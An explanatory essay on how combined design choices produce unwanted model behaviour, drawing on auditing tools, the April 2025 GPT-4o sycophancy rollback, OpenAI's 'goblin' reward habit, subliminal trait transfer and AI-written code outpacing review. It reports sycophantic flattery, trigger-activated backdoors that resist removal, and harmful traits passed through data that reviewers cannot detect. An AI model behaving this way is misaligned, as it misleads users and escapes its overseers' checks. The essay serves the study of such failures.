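Whether larger language models rely more on unwanted cues depends on the kind of cue. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) put shortcuts into the examples in a prompt and found that larger models lost more accuracy than smaller ones. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, also found that larger models used shortcuts more, but models used them much less when asked to reason step by step. *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026), which measured how much distracting text in a prompt influences a model's next word, may explain some of the disagreement. In both of the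 model families it tested, with up to 13 billion parameters, larger models were less influenced by distractions related in meaning to the question but more likely to copy words from irrelevant text.

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared three sizes of Tülu 3, a language model whose developers have published its training data. The versions have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and were fine-tuned on the same examples. Because of patterns in those examples, the models give unusually short answers in Malay and skip the usual introduction when a request contains the words "Write a Python function". The researchers measured reliance on each cue by adding it to ordinary prompts and counting how much more often the behaviour appeared. All three models clearly relied on the cues. The smallest did so most consistently, but reliance did not fall steadily with size.

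Larger models can also make an unwanted correlation harder to notice. In the experiments with blonde hair, a designer who looked only at average error would have concluded that the larger networks were better. Sarridis and colleagues found two models that scored within about two points of each other on ImageNet but had worst-group accuracies of 86.4% and 31.2% on the cars.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) tested how easily further training removes a planted behaviour that appears only after a certain trigger. When the trainers knew the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour at every model size. When they didn't, 4,096 examples removed it at only one of five sizes, 3 billion parameters. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, the trigger still worked on most prompts. One success is too few to show how the difficulty changes with size, but the results do show that not knowing the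 trigger was a serious obstacle in most of the models.

### AI inspectors

AI models can also do the inspecting, much faster than a person who spends 45 seconds on each class. Murray and colleagues built an automatic auditor called SURF, which searches for failures that match a written description, such as contradicting a user who is right. It uses a list of prompt properties, such as being in Russian or about cars. In each round, a language model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five of these properties, and another model scores the tested model's answers from 0 to 100. Properties that appear in the highest-scoring prompts get more weight in the next round. A typical search runs 15 copies of this process for 20 rounds each, which produces about 108,000 prompts.

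SURF found strange failures in commercial models. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The failure depends on the exact wording. In 20 attempts at each question, Haiku always rejected "Is 2+5=7?" but never rejected "Is (2+5)=7?", so a tester who used brackets would have missed the failure.

More computing power lets an inspector try more prompts, but even 108,000 prompts cover only a small share of the possible combinations. A list of 10,000 properties has about 50 million pairs. A prompt with five properties covers ten pairs, so the whole search would cover at most 1.08 million pairs, or about 2%. SURF does better when one property causes some failures on its own, because it gives that property more weight. This weighting doesn't help when two properties cause a failure only in combination.

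A larger search also cannot make up for a missing hypothesis, because someone has to write a description of each failure it looks for. A search for unjustified contradictions would not find a model that praises the work of one company's employees, however many prompts it tried. Inspectors could write more of the descriptions themselves, but in AuditBench the investigator often had the right evidence and still did not think of the right explanation. Even when a search has a description, it can be unclear why it finds little. SURF rarely found models using mathematics where it wasn't wanted, and Murray and colleagues could not tell whether the models handle this well or the search was less effective.

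The list of properties can have gaps too. Murray and colleagues took theirs from Tülu 3's training prompts and used it to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI as well. Those companies train on different data, so their models may have learned cues the list doesn't include.

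## How many small design decisions combine into one unwanted behaviour

Whatever its size, a model can be hard to check because its behaviour may come from dozens of choices about data, rewards and prompts, each of which looks sensible to a reviewer. In most systems, changing one of these choices also changes the effect of others, whereas a doctor could delete the asthma term from the pneumonia model without disturbing the rest.

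### Five harmless changes

Suppose a company scores how readily its chatbot agrees with users, and will not release an update that raises the score by more than four points. Its engineers have five changes, each of which raises the score by one point. They test each change separately, with a margin of error of two points either way. A one-point rise is within that margin, so the engineers dismiss it as noise and put all five changes into the update. Together the changes raise the score by five points, exceeding the limit.

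Adding up the five separate results would not help much, because the errors accumulate too. The margin on the sum is 2 × √5, or about 4.5 points, so a true rise of five is barely distinguishable from zero. A single test of the combined update is better, because its margin is two points and it would show a rise of more than four about 84% of the time. But the company has to think of testing for agreeableness and compare the update with the version before all five changes. If it released the changes one after another and compared each version only with the one before, it would see five small rises and never reach its limit.

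This example assumes that the effects simply add up. Two changes can also interact:

interaction = effect of both − effect of A alone − effect of B alone

If two design changes each raise the score by one point alone but raise it by four points together, their interaction adds two points. Twenty on-or-off choices make 190 pairs that might interact and 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. At one hour to train and test each combination, trying them all would take about 120 years. The number of combinations does not depend on the number of parameters, so even a small model can have more possible designs than anyone can test.

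### Changing anything changes everything

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) describes this problem from experience at Google and calls it the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A learning algorithm sets a model's parameters together, so a change in how one input behaves may change the best weights for all the others. The same can happen when designers add or remove an input, sample the data differently, or change when training stops.

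In one example, a company switches to new product numbers and keeps the old ones as an input to ease the transition. The model continues to rely on the old numbers for some products. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills them in, and the model loses an input it depends on. Keeping the old numbers was a reasonable precaution, and deleting outdated code is normally good practice.

Some systems combine the predictions of several models, which works well because the models make different mistakes. If engineers make one model more accurate but its remaining mistakes now coincide with those of the others, the combined predictions may become less accurate. Sculley and colleagues present all this as lessons from practice and do not measure how often it happens.

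In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of ResNet50 that differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the network's starting parameters. Most designers would not list the seed as a design decision. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated pictures, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones.

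The seed also affected how much language networks relied on gender. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT on the same text, then fine-tuned each copy 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. They measured the gender association of a profession like this:

association = similarity("a woman is walking", "a doctor is walking") − similarity("a man is walking", "a doctor is walking")

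They then compared the associations with the actual percentage of women in each profession in the United States. All the networks were about equally good at the task, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their ratings and people's. But the correlation between their gender associations and the employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A reviewer comparing the designs of the best and worst networks would have found that only the seed differed.

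D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification: the training data and the ordinary test leave open which of many equally accurate models the algorithm will produce. They illustrate it with a standard model of an epidemic, in which early cases grow at a rate of

β − 1/D

where β is the rate of transmission and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. Values of β = 0.3 and *D* = 10 give a growth rate of 0.2, and so do β = 0.7 and *D* = 2. Early case counts therefore cannot distinguish between them. Yet the first pair implies that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second implies less than 5%.

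A clean audit applies only to the copy that the auditor examined, because retraining the same design with another seed may produce a model that relies on a cue the audited copy ignored. If copies with the same test accuracy differ in how much they rely on gender, the designer can keep the one that relies on it least without losing test accuracy.

### Finding the choice that caused a problem

Once a team discovers that its model treats a group unfairly, it has to work out which of its choices are responsible. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) points out that the cause may lie anywhere from the decision about what to predict to how staff use the finished model. The paper argues that designers too often adjust the model until a fairness score improves, without looking for the cause.

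To see how hard the search is, Black and colleagues gave 37 students a 45-minute lecture on how choices at each stage can cause harm. The students, who had all taken a machine learning course, then had 30 minutes to discuss a harmful system in teams and suggest causes and remedies, but they struggled with both. The test was limited because it was short and the students had no real system to examine, but the researchers say the result matches their experience with practitioners.

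Black and colleagues also describe an investigation of Upstart, an American lender. In 2020 Upstart, the civil rights organisation NAACP and the law firm Relman Colfax agreed to examine whether Upstart's lending model discriminated by race. The investigators found a legally relevant difference in how often the model selected Black and white applicants. They then trained models on different combinations of inputs, looking for one with a smaller difference and similar accuracy. They found a somewhat less accurate candidate, but the search took so long that Upstart updated its model before they had finished. Black and colleagues think that tools for locating the cause, at any stage of the model's development, might have led to a better model sooner. That is plausible, because without such tools, every extra stage in the search would multiply the combinations to try.

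### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Its answers depended too much on what the user seemed to want to hear, which OpenAI's published guidelines for its models explicitly discourage.

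OpenAI often tests many small adjustments to its training separately, combines them into one model, and then evaluates that model for release. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and more recent data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

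Some invented scores show how this can happen. A user asks about a poor business plan, and the model produces a frank answer and a flattering one. The primary signal gives the frank answer 8 points and the flattering one 6. The engineers are considering two new signals, one based on thumbs-up ratings and one that rewards a friendly tone. Each has a weight of 0.2 and gives the frank answer 3 points and the flattering one 9.

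| Reward signals in use | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal only | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Primary signal and either new signal | 8.6 | 7.8 |
| Primary signal and both new signals | 9.2 | 9.6 |

An engineer who tests either new signal alone will see that the frank answer still wins. With both, training favours flattery.

OpenAI tested the combined model, but not for sycophancy. Results on its standard tests, which covered areas such as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy and was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Some of the experts who talk to each new model before its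 release gave the best warning. They said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though some were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy.

OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back an update with good results. It released the update, mainly because the trial users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. Recruiting more trial users might not have helped. The new reward signal trained the model to win users' approval, and the trial measured the same thing, so a flattering model could do well on both. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. A thumbs-up rating always comes from the person who wrote the prompt.

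OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear from users' feedback and OpenAI's monitoring. That night OpenAI tried to reduce the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

It is less clear how much the combination mattered. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that each change "may have played a part". It did not publish results for versions with one change left out, so the thumbs-up signal alone could have caused most of the unwanted behaviour. Lambert suspects that the model over-optimised this signal. He also argues that OpenAI added complexity to its training faster than it extended its tests. He is an outside commentator who relies on OpenAI's account, so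 his view is not independent evidence of the cause.

A year later, Anthropic had trouble with a much smaller change. On 16 April 2026 it added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, to make the answers shorter. Anthropic reports that this hurt the quality of the code in combination with other changes to the prompt. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* quotes the instruction, which allowed 25 words between actions and 100 words for a final answer unless the task needed more. A broader set of tests later found a 3% drop in quality, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. Two other changes had caused problems for different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general decline. Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problems at first.

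### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces another unwanted habit to a specific reward. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Since the launch, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

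The words became more common still with GPT-5.4, so OpenAI looked at where they occurred. ChatGPT let users choose a personality for the model. The instructions for the one called "Nerdy" asked for playful language, among other things. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Per response, it therefore produced

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times as many goblins as the rest of ChatGPT.

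The instructions explained part of this, but goblins had become more common from one model to the next, which suggested that training was reinforcing them. OpenAI used Codex, its programming agent, to compare answers to the same training task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward signal for the Nerdy personality scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI had wanted to reward a playful style, but the signal it used also favoured metaphors with creatures.

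That did not explain why goblins also appeared in other conversations, because the reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI tracked during training how often the words appeared with and without those instructions. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions doubled from 4% to 8% of answers with the instructions, they would also roughly double without them, from 0.05% to 0.1%.

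OpenAI also describes how the habit can pass from one model to the next. Developers reuse some of a model's answers as fine-tuning examples. If the reward has made goblins more common in those answers, the fine-tuned model learns to mention them more often, and its own answers may become examples in turn. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with an unusual number of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Sculley and colleagues had warned about such feedback loops in 2015, and noted that they are harder to detect when they work gradually. If each round makes a word only 50% more common, the word will be about 7.6 times as common after five rounds (1.5⁵).

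OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

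OpenAI gives good evidence of where the goblins clustered and which reward favoured them, although it does not say how large the preference was. The evidence that they spread from the Nerdy training is weaker, because both rates would also have risen together if another part of the training had favoured the words everywhere. Training the same model without the Nerdy reward would settle the question, but OpenAI does not report doing this. The accounts of the goblins and of GPT-4o both come from OpenAI, and outsiders would need its reward signals and training data to check them.

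OpenAI could search a huge number of answers for the word "goblin" with almost no errors, and split the results by model, personality or dataset. A subtle slant, such as agreeing too readily, is harder to measure because somebody has to judge every answer. Suppose the share of slanted answers rises from 1% to 2.75%, which is also an increase of 175%. A judge who recognises 80% of the slanted answers and wrongly flags 5% of the others will flag 5.75% of answers before the increase and 7.06% after it. That looks like an increase of only 23%, which a slight change in what users ask about might explain. Even with a searchable word, OpenAI took several months to find the cause.

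### Traits that pass through unrelated data

OpenAI could filter creature words out of its training data because it knew which words to look for. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that a model can pick up a trait from data that contain no visible trace of it. The researchers told a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that did not fit a strict number format, then fine-tuned another copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining numbers. The student developed a preference for owls. The study later appeared in *Nature*, and Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite.

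Harmful behaviour passed to students in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. They read many of the examples themselves and asked language models to detect the traits, but neither approach worked reliably.

The effect mostly required a teacher and student built on the same base model. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano affected another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5, a model from a different developer. This suggests that the numbers do not carry a general code for owls. Cloud and colleagues also prove that a small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, if both started from the same parameters. A simplified version of the argument is short. Let Δ be the difference between the teacher's parameters and the student's. For a given input, the two outputs differ by about *J*Δ, where *J* is a table of how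 much each parameter affects the output. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by

step = η JᵀJΔ

where η is a small positive number. The step points towards the teacher if its dot product with Δ is positive, and

Δ · step = η ‖JΔ‖²

can never be negative. The subject of the data does not matter. However, the proof covers only a single small step, and does not guarantee that any particular trait will appear in the student.

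Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, question how general the effect is. LoRA fine-tuning limits the change in the weights to a sum of simple pieces, and the designer chooses the maximum number of pieces. In the public models they studied, the effect was usually strongest at an intermediate number and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and in 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% for the original model.

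These results show that the effect is fragile in public models. But Cloud and colleagues found it most reliably with OpenAI's models, using a fine-tuning service whose unpublished method Nief and colleagues could not examine. The title of Nief and colleagues' paper therefore somewhat overstates their findings.

Nobody has shown that goblins spread subliminally, and the visible goblins in the data are enough to explain what happened. Still, a designer who reuses a model's answers cannot tell by reading them whether they will pass on an unwanted trait. Recording which model wrote each example would at least show when teacher and student share a base model, and the designer could then test the student itself.

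### When AI systems make the choices

AI systems now make many of the small decisions in software, including software for training other models. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite reports that AI writes at least 75% of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic also reported that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised it and approved the result.

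Suppose an AI system submits a new training procedure with 20 design choices, such as a filter for duplicate documents and a weight for each reward. The system can reasonably justify each choice, and the reviewer may agree with all 20. But reviewing the choices one at a time reveals little about how they interact, and 20 choices form 190 pairs. Reviewers also have less and less time to check each choice.

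*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests (sets of proposed code changes) from 802 developers. By April 2026, AI had written about 90% of them. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times. The table gives the share of pull requests that received each kind of review.

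| Kind of review | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written comment by a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests without any human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total roughly tripled, so the number without one grew about ninefold (3.1 × 32 / 11). This happened because there were too many pull requests to review, not because reviewers neglected AI's code in particular. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, those by AI were about as likely to get a human review as the others, and received about 9% more comments.

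The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise, and neither did other rough signs of faulty code. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss many defects. The measures would be especially likely to miss an unwanted correlation. The code that rewarded the Nerdy style presumably ran without errors, so nobody would have had a reason to reverse it until they noticed the goblins. The study also covers one company's business software, and reviewers of training procedures may be more careful or have even less time.

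Companies disagree about what people should still review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a debate between those who see human review as the bottleneck and those who want people to be accountable at every step. StrongDM, a software company, tells its AI agents that humans must not review the code.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a compromise that does not require people to read everything. An independent auditor would choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they could not, they would have to stop developing it until they could. They would need to thoroughly understand the design and how the code behaves, but they would not have to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour. That is realistic, since often nobody knows the causes. But a team could pass by correctly describing all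 20 of its choices without knowing their combined effect.

### Tests for combined effects

The most direct way to find which change caused an unwanted behaviour is to remove one change at a time and retrain the model. Sculley and colleagues recommend doing this regularly with a model's inputs, to find the ones it no longer needs. For an update with 20 changes, a team would have to train 21 models, one with all the changes and 20 that each leave one out.

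Removing one change at a time works well if a single change causes most of the effect. In the example with five changes, however, each removal would lower agreeableness by only one point, which is within the two-point margin of error. To reduce the margin to half a point, the engineers would need 16 times as many test conversations, because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of their number. They might also need to train several copies of each version with different seeds, since the seed alone can change a model's behaviour.

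Removing one change can also have no effect when either of two changes is enough to cause the behaviour. Suppose the two new reward signals in the business plan example each had a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.2. Either one alone would make the flattering answer win by 9.6 to 9.2. If an engineer removed just one, the model would still learn to flatter, and the engineer might conclude that neither signal was responsible.

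A factorial experiment avoids this by training a version for every combination of changes. With five changes there are 32 versions, and each change is present in 16 of them and absent from the other 16. Comparing the two averages reduces the margin for each change from two points to half a point without any extra conversations per version. The same 32 versions also measure the interaction between any two changes to within about one point. The difficulty is the number of models:

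| What the team wants to measure | Models for 5 changes | Models for 20 changes |
|---|---|---|
| The effect of removing each change | 6 | 21 |
| The effect of each change and each pair | at least 16 | at least 211 |
| Every combination | 32 | 1,048,576 |

The 211 models correspond to one baseline, 20 single effects and 190 pairwise interactions. Even then, the team would have to assume that none of the 1,140 groups of three decisions has an effect of its own.

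Trying every combination is realistic for small models. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, apply the idea to predicting whether Americans on low incomes have public health insurance. They list nine ordinary decisions, such as whether to group ages into bands and whether to leave out race, each with two to five options. This gives 61,440 combinations, which a computer could work through in about a week at ten seconds each. For each one they calculate an unfairness score, which is the larger of two gaps between racial groups:

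unfairness = max(gap in true positive rate, gap in false positive rate)

The true positive rate is the share of insured people the model correctly labels as insured, and the false positive rate is the share of uninsured people it wrongly labels as insured. Simson and colleagues also vary how they test a finished model, for example by including or excluding small groups. They report that the same model can get very different scores depending on these choices, so a company could make a discriminatory model look fair by choosing a favourable test. An auditor should ask how a score was calculated before comparing it with a limit.

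Few teams could afford even 21 full training runs of a large language model. Teams can run factorial experiments on a system prompt, since changing a line of instructions requires no training. They can also experiment on a smaller model, but the effects may differ in a larger one.

OpenAI's search for the goblins needed less compute. It scored existing answers with each reward signal, which requires no new training, so a team can check many signals quickly. But somebody first has to suspect the word. Answers with goblins may also differ from the others in ways the reward is meant to favour, such as being more playful throughout. To test whether the word itself changes the score, a designer could replace "goblin" with "bug" in the same answer and score it again. Even if one signal gives higher scores to a behaviour, that does not show what training will produce. In the business plan example,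 both new signals clearly score flattery higher, but at a weight of 0.2 either would be harmless without the other.

A team can also test the finished update and refuse to release it if it behaves badly, whatever the cause. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to block releases for problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and other results looked good. The Decoder reports that Anthropic will now require every change to a system prompt to pass a broad set of tests for each model.

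These rules take time and will delay some sound updates. If each of 50 independent tests wrongly fails a sound update 1% of the time, about 40% of sound updates will fail at least one. Relying on testers' impressions will cause further delays, because a sense that a model is slightly off is often wrong or unimportant. Still, a test for sycophancy would probably have stopped the April update, and it would have cost far less than retraining the model without each change.

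Release tests cover only the behaviours someone thought to list. OpenAI published its new rules in May 2025, and six months later it launched GPT-5.1, which kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI discovered this because users complained about the model's manner and one researcher happened to have noticed the word "goblin".
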